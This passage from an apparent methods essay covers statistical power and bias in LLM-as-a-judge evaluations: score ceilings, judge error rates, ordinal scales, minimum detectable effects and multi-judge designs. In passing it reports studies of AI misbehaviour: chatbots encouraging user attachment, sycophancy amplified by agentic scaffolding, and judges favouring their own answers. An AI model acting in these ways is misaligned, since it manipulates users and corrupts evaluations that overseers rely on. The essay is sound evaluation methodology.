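If the judge is also two points too lenient, 75% of the first system's answers and 81% of the second's receive a 10. The difference falls to 0.07, and the evaluation needs about 870 items per system, 2.2 times as many as without the cap. The leniency reduces power because it pushes most of the answers into the top score. On a scale with more room at the top, it would raise both systems' scores equally and leave the difference unchanged.

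A Tobit model can be used to check for a ceiling. It treats a top score as "at least this good" and estimates the difference on a hidden scale without a cap. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of whether personalised AI scenarios make distant policy risks feel closer, applied it to people's ratings of their own attitudes. In one experiment, the scenarios raised the share of participants at the top of the scale by 7 to 11 percentage points, and the Tobit estimates were larger than the ordinary ones. In another, there was no evidence from the Tobit model that a ceiling had hidden an effect. The method assumes a shape for the hidden distribution, and it can't be used to rank two answers that both scored 10.

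Scores that bunch at the bottom of the scale can cause the same problem, as in *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how far chatbots encourage users to treat them as companions. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, scored every reply in the same 800 conversations with eight chatbots, from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3 (actively encourages attachment). The simulated user pressed for attachment or dependence in only some of the conversations. Claude gave 52.4% of the replies a 0, while GPT-5.2 gave 8.9% a 0 and 61.4% a 1.

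*CoMPASS* made 160 comparisons between conversations with and without pressure. Of these, 128 were significant with Claude's scores but only 78 with GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2's average was about 0.66 points above Claude's over all replies, but 0.92 above in the conversations without pressure, where Claude's scores were lowest. This narrowed the gap between the two conditions, which a constant increase would have left unchanged. By GPT-5.2's scores, the two Claude chatbots even seemed to encourage attachment less under pressure than without it. *CoMPASS* traces the problem to a clause in the rubric. For three of the seven criteria, judges were supposed to give ordinary sympathy for a distressed user a 1 instead of a 0, and GPT-5.2 probably did this for all seven.

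The two judges ranked the eight chatbots in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.98) because the chatbots differed so much. But the highest average was 7.1 times the lowest with Claude's scores and 2.4 times with GPT-5.2's. When leniency shifts all of a judge's scores by the same amount, the difference between two averages stays the same but their ratio changes. Adding 0.66 to Claude's highest and lowest averages, 0.987 and 0.139, brings the ratio down to about 2.1. A claim that one model behaves "seven times worse" than another on a rating scale therefore depends heavily on where the judge's zero point is.

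### Judges that pass or fail

For a pass/fail judge, two numbers replace a and b. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and specificity is the share of good answers that it passes. If a system's true failure rate is f, the judge reports a failure rate of

sensitivity × f + (1 − specificity) × (1 − f).

The reported difference between two systems' pass rates is the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) derives the same factor, which statisticians call Youden's J. The factor is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes and fails answers at random.

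Suppose two models fail on 10% and 7% of items, and a lenient judge catches 60% of the failures and wrongly fails 2% of the good answers. The judge's errors multiply the true difference by 0.60 + 0.98 − 1 = 0.58. It reports failure rates of 7.8% and 6.1%, so the 3-point difference shrinks to about 1.7 points. If each model answers its own set of items, detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 1,350 items per model with a perfect judge and about 3,340 with this one.

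The missed failures account for about half of the increase. If the judge still caught 60% of failures but never failed a good answer, it would need about 2,340 items per model. The other thousand items are needed because the judge wrongly fails 2% of good answers. Good answers far outnumber bad ones, so these errors make up almost a quarter of all the failures reported for the worse model.

*Balanced Accuracy* concludes that a judge with a higher J gives a stronger signal when comparing models. That holds for the size of the reported difference but not always for power. A severe judge that catches 98% of failures and wrongly fails 10% of good answers has a J of 0.88, compared with 0.58 for the lenient judge. It would still need about 3,250 items per model, almost as many as the lenient judge, because its false alarms outnumber the rare real failures. When failures are rare, as they are in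 many safety tests, false alarms can reduce power as much as missed failures do.

The bias in a single pass rate also varies with the system's true accuracy. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. Its pass rate overstates the accuracy of any system whose true accuracy is below 75% and understates it above that. The same judge can therefore look lenient on a weak model and severe on a strong one, even with constant error rates. The bias narrows the measured difference between the models but does not reverse it, as long as J is above zero.

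### A judge that favours one system

More data can make up for all the losses of power described so far, but not for a judge that is more lenient to one system than to the other. In the linear model, each system then has its own constant, so the difference in score contains an extra term, a₂ − a₁, that does not shrink as items are added.

Suppose the judge with the full scale and errors of 0.6 gives one of two systems an extra 0.2 points on every item, though the systems are equally good on average. With 50 items, the difference will be significant about 13% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. With 500 items it will be significant about 74% of the time, and with 5,000 nearly always. In simulations for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), the false positive rate of uncorrected tests peaked at 92% to 95% on a seven-point scale when the judge's bias differed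 between the groups being compared.

Favouritism can also reverse a real difference. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example in which a developer raises a system's true pass rate from 63% to 65%. The judge correctly fails 95% of bad answers from both versions, but it passes 90% of good answers from the old version and only 87% from the new one, perhaps because the new style is unfamiliar. The reported pass rate then falls from 58.55% to 58.30%, so a 2-point improvement looks like a quarter-point decline. A check of the judge's overall accuracy could easily miss the 3-point gap that causes this.

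It is less clear how often judges show such favouritism. One obvious candidate is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. Comparing the scores a judge gives itself with those it gives others isn't enough to measure this, because its own answers may really be better. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten models judge 300 selections three times each, and used a regression to separate self-preference from the severity of each judge and the quality of each model's work. It also found that labels naming the source of a selection biased the scores in both directions. Hiding the source is an easy precaution, though a judge may still recognise the style.

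*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) tested judges from two model families on both families' answers, using a detailed rubric. For each family's judges, the average scores for the two sets of answers were around 0.87 and differed by at most 0.012. Each family had only one model, so the experiment could not separate self-preference from the judges' other habits. Anand found that self-preference explained only 0.8% to 4.8% of the variance in how judges disagreed about particular systems.

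Length may matter more. On the public prompt sets in Anand's study, differences in length explained 13% to 17% of the variance between systems' scores. Some of this may be legitimate, since a longer answer can be more complete. If it isn't, a developer can raise a model's score by making it wordier, and every judge that shares the preference for length will also score the wordier model higher.

We can't tell from judge scores alone which of these is true. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that the usual statistical models for removing such biases can't estimate them from the judge's verdicts, so the size of the correction comes from the analyst's prior assumptions. The exception is a preference for whichever answer comes first, because the analyst can swap the order of the same two answers and see whether the verdict changes. The analyst can't similarly make an answer longer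 while keeping its quality exactly the same. Estimating favouritism therefore requires outside evidence, such as human ratings of answers from both systems.

### False interactions and reversed averages

A scale with ends or steps can also make a judge appear to favour one system when it doesn't. Suppose a strict judge gives two systems a 7 and a 9. A second judge is two points more lenient to every system, but the scale stops at 10, so it gives them a 9 and a 10. The better system's lead is two points with the first judge and one with the second, so an auditor who compares the leads might conclude that the second judge is biased towards the weaker system. Statisticians call this pattern an interaction, because the effect of one factor (the system) seems to depend on another (the judge).

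Rounding can do the same in the middle of the scale. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), which is about auditing whether several influences on a model's answers act separately or in combination, gives an example. An answer has a hidden score of 2.2, which is reported as 2 because it is below 2.5. Two influences each add 0.2 to the hidden score. Either one alone leaves the reported score at 2, but together they raise the hidden score to 2.6, which is reported as 3. The reported score therefore changes only when both influences are present, even though their effects simply add up on the hidden scale.

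To see how often this misleads a test, the researchers built 150 datasets from real model answers, with no interaction on the hidden scale, and then rounded the answers. Their test reported at least one interaction in 40% of the datasets. The figure was still 20% when they did not count cases where rounding alone should produce a detectable interaction. They concluded that the test was working properly and that rounding had created real interactions in the reported answers. Auditors who find an interaction should therefore check whether it also appears on another scale before attributing it to a bias in the judge.

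Ratings are ordinal, so their order is known but the distances between them are not, a problem Yamauchi (2020) describes in *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes*. The step from 8 to 9 may represent a larger improvement than the step from 5 to 6, so it is unclear what a one-point difference means, and comparing two such differences is even harder. One response is to choose a scale on which leniency is closer to constant. On the GIM benchmark, Patel and colleagues model leniency as a constant in logits. Under this model, a lenient judge can narrow the raw gap between a middling score and a high one without changing the gap in logits.

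Treating ratings as numbers with equal steps can produce false positives, hide real effects and even reverse the order of averages, as Liddell and Kruschke (2018) showed in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*. They surveyed articles in three leading psychology journals that mentioned Likert scales, which offer a few ordered answers. Every article that analysed ordinal data treated the ratings this way.

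A cap on scores can reverse the ranking of two systems when one is more erratic than the other. Suppose the first system's answers have an average quality of 9.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the second's have an average of 9.3 with a standard deviation of 2. If the judge can't score above 10, the first system's average stays at about 9.0, but the second's falls to 8.8 because the cap lowers the scores of its best answers and leaves its low scores unchanged. Collecting more items would make the evaluation more likely to rank the systems in the wrong order.

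Liddell and Kruschke recommend an ordered-probit model instead. It treats each rating as coming from a hidden, normally distributed quality and estimates the cut points between adjacent ratings. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* gives a real example in which ordinary averages strongly favored one of two films, while the ordered-probit model strongly favored the other and fitted the ratings much better.

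Researchers have argued for decades about how much this matters in ordinary work, and an average is easier to explain than a hidden quality. The hidden quality may also be the wrong thing to measure. If users only need an answer that earns a 10, a better one doesn't help them more, and the first system in the example above is preferable. The danger is greatest when many scores sit at one end of the scale and the two systems' scores have different spreads. Both are quick to check in the full distribution of scores.

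### Points or standard deviations?

A threshold in raw points can mislead when comparing evaluations, because the spread of scores across the scale varies by judge and item set. Anand had nine judges score answers to four sets of items on a scale from 0 to 5. Three sets were samples from well-known public collections, and Anand assembled the fourth from items on which systems' scores had differed widely in a small trial. For each set, the table gives the significance threshold for a difference between two systems, with one judge and 30 items, first in points and then relative to the standard deviation of the systems' average scores on that set.

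| Item set | Threshold in points | Threshold in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Screened by Anand | 1.24 | 1.77 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.71 | 1.57 |
| MT-Bench | 0.63 | 2.67 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.58 | 2.31 |

In standard deviations, the screened set is second best of the four, though it is worst by a wide margin in points. MT-Bench falls from second best in points to worst in standard deviations. The systems' averages covered 2.63 points on the screened set and 1.09 on MT-Bench. A difference has to be larger in points to stand out on the screened set, but the differences there are also much larger. Ranking evaluations by raw points therefore favors those with compressed scores.

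The choice of units also affects how much judges seem to disagree. Anand compared five open-weight judges and found that disagreement in raw scores was 2.92 times as large between model families as within them. The ratio fell to 2.17 after adjusting for how much of the scale each judge used, so part of the apparent disagreement about systems came from differences in scale use.

Standard deviations also have a weakness, because they depend on which systems are in the study. Adding a few very weak models increases the spread between systems, which makes the same threshold look smaller even though the evaluation is no better at separating the two best. Raw points are also the right unit for checking whether a reported lead on one benchmark exceeds that benchmark's threshold, provided the judge and the scale are the same. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), a study of demographic bias in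 models' decisions, lists the minimum detectable effect of each test in both units.

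## How small a difference can a given number of items detect?

A developer can estimate an evaluation's minimum detectable effect (MDE) before running it in full. *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (2022) credits the idea to Bloom (1995) and recommends it for comparing machine-translation systems. Miller gives a version for language models.

### The formula and two examples

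If systems A and B answer the same items, the number of items needed is

n = (z(α/2) + z(β))² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | Number of independent items |
| δ | The MDE |
| α | False positive rate when the systems are equally good, usually 5% |
| β | Chance of missing a true difference of size δ, usually 20%, which makes the power 80% |
| z(p) | The point that a standard bell curve exceeds with probability p: 1.96 for α/2 = 2.5%, 0.84 for β = 20% |
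| ω² | Variance, across items, of the difference between the two systems' expected scores (a system's expected score on an item is its average over many attempts) |
| σ_A², σ_B² | Average variance of each system's score when it answers the same item repeatedly |
| K_A, K_B | Number of times each system answers each item |

The two z values add up to 2.80, which is where the 2.8 standard errors in the first section come from. Solving the formula for δ gives the MDE for a fixed number of items:

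δ = (z(α/2) + z(β)) × √((ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / n)

Miller's formula is for benchmarks in general and has no term for the judge. It still accounts for a judge's random errors, because they increase the variances. But it leaves out disagreement among judges about which system is better, and adding items can't reduce that disagreement. Anand points out this gap, which makes the MDEs below best cases for an evaluation with one judge.

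In Miller's first example, scores run from 0 to 1, ω² is 1/9, and each system always gets the same score on the same item. Detecting a difference of 3 percentage points then takes 2.80² × (1/9) / 0.03², or about 969 items. Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. But the 1/9 is slightly off. Miller assumes that the two systems' expected scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. Those assumptions give an ω² of 1/12, which would lower the requirement to about 727 items. To get 1/9, the correlation would have to be one third.

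The second example adds variation between attempts, with σ² = 1/6 for each system, and fixes the number of questions at 198. If each system answers every question once, the MDE is 13.2%. If each answers ten times and the scores are averaged, the MDE falls to 7.5%. Unlimited attempts would lower it only to about 6.6%, because repeated answers don't reduce the variation that comes from the choice of questions. Using the same 1,980 answers per system on 1,980 different questions would give an MDE of about 4.2%. Repeated answers are therefore mainly useful when new questions are scarce.

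*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that the gain occurs on existing benchmarks. With scores paired by question, the noise from varying answers was larger than the noise from the choice of questions for most pairs of models. Miller advises against removing this noise by lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, because doing so changes the behaviour under test. In one of Miller's examples, it also triples the variance between questions.

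### What this means on a scale from 1 to 10

When each system answers each item once, the terms in the formula's second bracket sum to the variance of the item-by-item differences. The MDE is then 2.80 times the standard deviation of those differences, divided by the square root of the number of items. The table uses a standard deviation of 1.7 points.

| Items | Standard error | Significance threshold | MDE (80% power) |
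|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| 80 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| 200 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 500 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

Like the standard error, the MDE is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so using 33 times as many items (1,000 instead of 30) makes it only about six times smaller. Detecting a true lead of 0.2 points, such as 8.8 against 8.6, takes about 570 items, and a lead of 0.1 takes about 2,270. The MDE given for 30 items is slightly too low, because the normal approximation behind the formula is less accurate in small samples.

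A standard deviation of 1.7 is realistic for this scale. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) measured the sources of variance in judges' scores for five models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions scored from 1 to 10. If two models' item effects correlate at 0.5 and the remaining noise is independent, its figures imply that the score differences between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have a standard deviation of about 1.4. For Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B, whose scores were more erratic, it would be about 2.1. With 80 items, the MDE would be 0.44 for the first pair and 0.65 for the second.

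### Estimating the standard deviation

Analysts usually estimate the standard deviation from a pilot. Both systems answer a few dozen items from the same source as the final set, the intended judge scores the answers, and the analyst calculates the standard deviation of the item-by-item score differences. Scores from an earlier evaluation also work if the judge, rubric and kind of system are similar. *MedHELM* (2025), a collection of medical benchmarks, reports an MDE for each benchmark, calculated from its own results and averaged over pairs of its nine models. These MDEs range at least tenfold, from 0.008 on one benchmark to 0.087 on another, so a value borrowed from a different test can be badly wrong.

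A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If 30 items give a standard deviation of 1.7, and the differences are roughly normal, the 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from about 1.35 to 2.3. The number of items needed depends on the square of the standard deviation, so detecting a 0.3-point difference could take from 160 to 455 items. A cautious developer would plan for a value in the upper part of the interval.

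The difference found in a pilot is an even weaker guide. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of models editing code, had a pilot with an average improvement of 0.119 and a standard deviation of 0.309. The paper used both in a sample-size calculation, which gave 55 pairs. But the improvement in a pilot may be mostly luck. In the 30-item pilot above, the standard error of the difference is 0.31, so the systems could be equal and still appear 0.3 points apart. It is safer to take only the standard deviation from the pilot and set δ to the smallest difference that would change a decision.

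The pilot's standard deviation also includes the judge's inconsistency when it scores the same answer twice. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored the same responses 50 times each, and the scores for a given question had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points. Noise of that size in both systems' scores would make up a quarter of the variance used for the table above. Averaging five judge scores per answer would remove most of this noise, but would lower the MDE at 200 items only from 0.34 to 0.30.

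### How much pairing helps

If both systems' scores have the same standard deviation and a correlation of r, the standard deviation of their differences is √(2(1 − r)) times that of either system's scores. At r = 0.5 the factor is 1, so two systems whose scores each have a standard deviation of 1.7 would give the values in the table. If they answered separate sets of 200 items instead, the MDE would be 0.48, and each would need 400 items to bring it down to 0.34. At r = 0.8, pairing lowers the MDE for 200 shared items to 0.21, the same as for 500 items at r = 0.5. Two versions of one model often make similar mistakes, which raises r, so a test can detect smaller differences between them than between unrelated models.

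For pass/fail scores, the MDE depends on how often the two systems get different results, because items that both pass or both fail don't show which is better. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) approximates the MDE as 2.80 × √(d/n), where d is the share of items with different results and n is the number of items. It compared methods for answering questions about long videos, with 200 questions per comparison. Two ways of choosing video frames gave different results on 27.5% of the questions, so the MDE was 10.4 percentage points. Adding a transcript of the speech changed the result on only 7% of questions, so the MDE was 5.2 points.

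Without a pilot, a rule of thumb can supply d. Across many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is a model's pass rate. For two systems that each pass about 80% of 500 items, the rule gives an MDE of 5 points.

The same arithmetic applies when a judge picks the better of two answers. In *The Resolution Blind Spot*, Zhang and Fan (2026) had a judge compare versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on 144 prompts, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. They dropped ties and any verdict that changed with the order, which removed 15% to 23% of the prompts in close contests. On the remaining prompts, the test had 80% power only if the better version's true win rate was at least about 63%. Detecting a 55% win rate with the same power would take 983 prompts if a fifth of them gave no clear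 verdict. Verdicts changed with the order more often when the two versions were close, so the share of usable prompts falls as the difference gets smaller and more of them are needed.

This led the developers to reject a version that was better at multiple-choice questions in computer science. The judge had split its verdicts 61–61 between the new version and the one in use, so they kept the old one. On 1,359 of the multiple-choice questions, the new version scored 70.8% and the old one 67.9%, a significant difference. Their written answers may still have been equally good, since multiple-choice questions test something else. But the judge's comparison had only a 16% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%, so the tie was poor evidence that the versions were equal.

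### Items that come in groups

The formula assumes independent items. Many evaluations break this assumption by asking several questions about one text, translating a question into several languages, or scoring every reply in a conversation. If a system does badly on one item in such a group, it will probably do badly on the others too, so each additional item adds less information than an independent one would.

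Miller measured the effect with Anthropic's models using clustered standard errors, which account for groups of questions. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large as the one calculated as if the questions were independent, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,030 independent questions. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, the multilingual test in the Galleon and Dreadnought example, and 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test.

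These ratios are for one model's average. The ratio for a difference between two models can be smaller because pairing removes the difficulty both models share. Groups still matter when one model has an advantage specific to some passages, so the analyst should calculate the clustered standard error from the item-by-item differences.

When items come in groups of equal size m, the variance of the average difference increases by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the design effect, where ρ is the correlation between differences within a group. Suppose a safety test has 200 items, made up of 40 scenarios with five rewordings each. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 200 items give about as much precision as 67 independent ones, and the MDE on the scale above rises from 0.34 to 0.58.

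The design effect can invalidate a power calculation. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* repeated 36 tasks 13 times in its main experiment, which made 468 pairs per model, far more than the 55 from its pilot. The design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, depending on the model and the outcome, and at 12.4 the 468 pairs provide only as much information as about 38 independent pairs. The paper therefore treated each task as one observation and stated that its original power calculation no longer applied. A pilot for a grouped evaluation should include whole groups, as Miller recommends, because a few scattered items can't show how similar the items in a group are.

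### The price of many comparisons

Comparing four models with one another involves six tests, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. At least one of the six differences was significant in 19% of the simulations. (If the tests were independent it would be 26%, but they overlap because each model is in three of them.)

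The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. In the simulation, it reduced the chance of any false positive to 4%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee but is slightly less strict, because it relaxes the threshold after each significant result. Mandujano Reyes also compared six real models of about 7 billion parameters on 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three did after correction with either method.

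A stricter threshold raises the MDE. With six comparisons, each test has to be significant at 0.83% instead of 5%, so z(α/2) rises from 1.96 to 2.64 and the multiplier from 2.80 to 3.48. For 200 items on the scale from 1 to 10, the MDE rises from 0.34 to 0.42 points, and detecting a 0.34-point difference would take about 310 items. If the developer only wants to compare three new models with the current one, there are three tests and the MDE is 0.39 points.

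Further comparisons raise the MDE slowly. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) studied 37 models that filled in questionnaires in place of the same 100 people. Comparing every model with every other makes 666 pairs, and a full Bonferroni correction raises the MDE from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations. Detecting the same difference would take about three times as many respondents with 666 comparisons as with one.

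A large sample can reveal small differences even after correction for multiple comparisons. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to propose possible biases in other models' hiring, lending and university admission decisions, then tested each on up to 2,500 paired applications with a Bonferroni correction. It detected effects of about 3 percentage points. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often.

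The correction has to count every comparison the developer looked at, including those left out of the final report. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, enforces this by correcting for all pairs of models. A developer who names a single comparison before seeing any scores needs no correction.

### MDE or significance threshold?

Some papers use "minimum detectable difference" to mean the significance threshold. Anand defines it as 1.96 standard errors of the difference, and Wang uses it for the difference that gives a p-value of 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the systems were equally good.) MedHELM and Miller use 2.80 standard errors, which corresponds to 80% power, so their MDE is about 1.43 times the significance threshold for the same data.

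On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, Wang puts the smallest significant difference between typical models at 11 percentage points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging over repeated answers. The corresponding minimum detectable effects (MDEs) are roughly 16, 11, and 3 to 6 points.

Comparing figures without converting them can reverse a conclusion. Anand's threshold for MT-Bench in the previous section, 0.63 points with 30 items, corresponds to an MDE of 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 5. On a scale from 1 to 10, that MDE is about 1.6, which is larger than the 0.87 in the table above, although the unconverted 0.63 is smaller. Anand's figure also includes disagreement among judges, which the table leaves out.

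*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of gender bias in essays that students wrote with AI help, found a significant difference smaller than the MDE. With 20 essays per gender in one condition, the MDE was 0.91 standard deviations, but an observed difference of 0.66 was significant (p = 0.045).

The paper rightly advises caution about that result. When power is low, only exaggerated differences reach significance. Suppose one system is truly 0.2 points better and the evaluation has 50 items with a standard deviation of 1.7. The evaluation then has about a 13% chance of finding a significant difference, and any significant difference must be at least 0.47 points, more than twice the true one.

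### Why power calculated afterwards is no help

After a non-significant result, researchers sometimes calculate the power their test would have had if the true difference equalled the observed one. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, showed that this "observed power" adds no information to the p-value, which determines it completely. A p-value of 0.05 always gives an observed power of about 50%, and in an ordinary test like those above, a higher p-value always gives less. If a system leads by 0.12 points on 200 items, with a standard error of 0.12, the p-value is 0.32 and the observed power is 17%. With that lead and standard error, the observed power would be 17% whether the systems were equal or the evaluation had missed a real difference.

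Some papers on language models still report observed power. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an "achieved power" above 0.99 for its main result, a 12.8-point difference with a p-value below 0.001. A result that significant always has high observed power, so the figure adds no evidence for it.

An MDE calculated from the finished data also can't rule out larger differences. In an example from Hoenig and Heisey, the observed effect is 2 with a standard error of 1.03, which just misses significance. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01, so the data don't rule out a true effect of 4, even though the test would have detected an effect that large 97% of the time.

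Once the scores are in, the confidence interval is the better guide. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a pilot study of long-term memory in language models, found a difference of 0.009 between two methods, with an interval from −0.014 to 0.033. The method that scored higher might therefore be slightly worse than the other, no different, or better by several times the measured difference. Hoenig and Heisey recommend an equivalence test for researchers who want to claim that two systems are practically equal. The researcher chooses the largest difference that would not matter, ideally before seeing the data, and claims equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that margin of zero.

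## Why can adding more items fail to help?

Adding items makes each judge's estimate of the difference between two models more precise, but it doesn't make different judges agree on which model is better. The formula for the minimum detectable effect implies that enough items can detect any difference, however small, but this holds only if the difference is the same for different judges. In the *CyclicJudge* experiment, Zhu and colleagues had five models judge their own and one another's answers to the MT-Bench questions. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, GPT-5.2 led Gemini 3 Flash by 0.47 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Gemini led by 0.17 points when it was the judge and by 0.19 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was.

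*Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which compares models on creative marketing tasks, also found that changing the judge often changed how the models ranked. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, gave comparatively high ratings to Llama 3 405B.

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced in 1963, can measure how much such disagreements matter. It estimates a separate variance for each source of error, whereas older test theory treated all error as a single quantity. Researchers can then work out which sources of error would shrink with more items.

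### The parts of a score

If every judge scores every system on every item several times, each score is the sum of an overall average and the eight parts in the table.

| Part | What it means | When comparing two systems |
|---|---|---|
| System (s) | The system is better or worse than others overall | This is the difference of interest |
| Item (i) | The item is hard or easy for every system | Cancels |
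| Judge (j) | The judge is lenient or severe to every system | Cancels |
| Item-by-judge (ij) | The judge is lenient or severe on this item | Cancels |
| System-by-item (si) | The system does unusually well or badly on this item | Remains |
| Judge-by-system (sj) | The judge favours or disfavours this system | Remains |
| Three-way (sij) | The judge favours or disfavours this system on this item | Remains |
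| Repeat noise (e) | The judge scores the same answer differently the next time | Remains |

The parts that remain give each system's average an error with a variance of

σ_δ² = σ_si²/n_i + σ_sj²/n_j + σ_sij²/(n_i × n_j) + σ_e²/(n_i × n_j × n_r)

where n_i, n_j and n_r are the numbers of items, judges and repeats. Both systems have such an error, so the variance of their difference is 2σ_δ² and the significance threshold is 1.96 × √(2σ_δ²).

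Adding items shrinks every term except σ_sj²/n_j, which reflects judges' preferences for particular systems. A judge's preference for a system affects that system's scores on all items, so averaging over more items doesn't reduce it, but averaging over judges with different preferences does. If a single judge scores unlimited items, the other three terms shrink to zero and the threshold falls only to 1.96 × √(2σ_sj²).

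The same variances give the reliability of the systems' averages, σ_s²/(σ_s² + σ_δ²). This is the share of the variance between systems that would carry over to other items and judges, and researchers conventionally want at least 0.8. With one judge and unlimited items, it rises to

σ_s²/(σ_s² + σ_sj²)

which is the single-judge limit. If judges' preferences for particular systems vary as much as the systems themselves, for example, the limit is 0.5.

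### Anand's measurements

The algebra is standard, but Anand measured the variances for LLM judges in an experiment with about 350,000 judgments. For the three public item sets, 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each) answered the items, and nine judges scored every answer three times from 0 to 5. The screened set used a slightly different group of systems. Six of the judges were current models from two developers. The other three were a deliberately weak model, an older model of a kind often used in published papers, and a second copy of one of the six, accessed through a different provider.

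In the table, the thresholds apply to one judge drawn from the nine.

| Item set | Threshold, 30 items | Threshold, unlimited items | Single-judge limit, nine judges | Single-judge limit, six current judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened by Anand | 1.24 | 1.09 | 0.746 | 0.929 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.792 | 0.918 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.706 | 0.829 |
| MT-Bench | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.600 | 0.798 |

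On MT-Bench, going from 30 items to an unlimited number lowers the threshold only from 0.63 to 0.47 points. At 80% power, the smallest detectable difference falls from 0.90 to 0.68.

With all nine judges, the estimated limit on reliability is below 0.8 for every item set, although Arena-Hard's 95% interval (0.69 to 0.86) includes 0.8. Without the three unusual judges, the limit exceeds 0.8 for three of the four sets and falls just short for MT-Bench. Anand therefore treats the result from the six current judges as the main one. A single current judge can be reliable enough on a well-chosen set of items, but adding more items can't raise its reliability above the limit.

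Anand also compared independent sets of answers from the same system, where any significant difference is a false positive. Only 2.5% of these comparisons were significant, fewer than the intended 5%. This suggests that random noise isn't producing too many false positives, but it can't rule out favouritism between different systems, because any bias towards a system would affect both sets of its answers equally.

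### More judges or more items?

The table uses the formula and Anand's figures for MT-Bench to compare four designs in which every judge scores every answer once. With nine judges in the pool, the system variance is 0.044, the system-by-item variance is 0.286 and the three-way variance is 0.267. The published thresholds imply a judge-by-system variance of about 0.029 and repeat noise of about 0.10.

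| Items | Judges | Judge-by-system term | Other three terms | Threshold | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 300 | 1 | 0.029 | 0.002 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| 30 | 4 | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| 300 | 4 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.26 | 0.84 |

Adding three judges lowers the threshold more than using ten times as many items does, and takes 120 calls per system instead of 300. On AlpacaEval 2, Anand found that one judge would need 153 items to be as reliable as two judges with 30 items.

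Adding judges eventually stops helping too, because the system-by-item term doesn't depend on the number of judges. With 30 MT-Bench items, even unlimited judges would raise the reliability only to 0.82, which is why Anand finds that it takes 25 judges to reach 0.8. Four or five judges would be enough with 100 similar items. With 30 items and only current models in the pool, Anand's figure falls from 25 to five judges.

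For a fixed number of judge calls, the error is smallest when the first two terms of the formula are about equal. They are equal when the ratio of items to judges matches the ratio of the system-by-item variance to the judge-by-system variance, which is about ten to one for MT-Bench. Anand's best designs for MT-Bench are close to this ratio, with 30 items and 4 judges for 120 calls per system, 60 items and 6 judges for 360, and 108 items and 10 judges for 1,080. For the screened items, on which judges disagree more about systems, the best design for 120 calls has 20 items and 6 judges.

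None of the best designs repeats a judgment. A repeat reduces only the last term of the formula, while using the same call for another item or judge reduces that term by the same amount and also reduces other terms.

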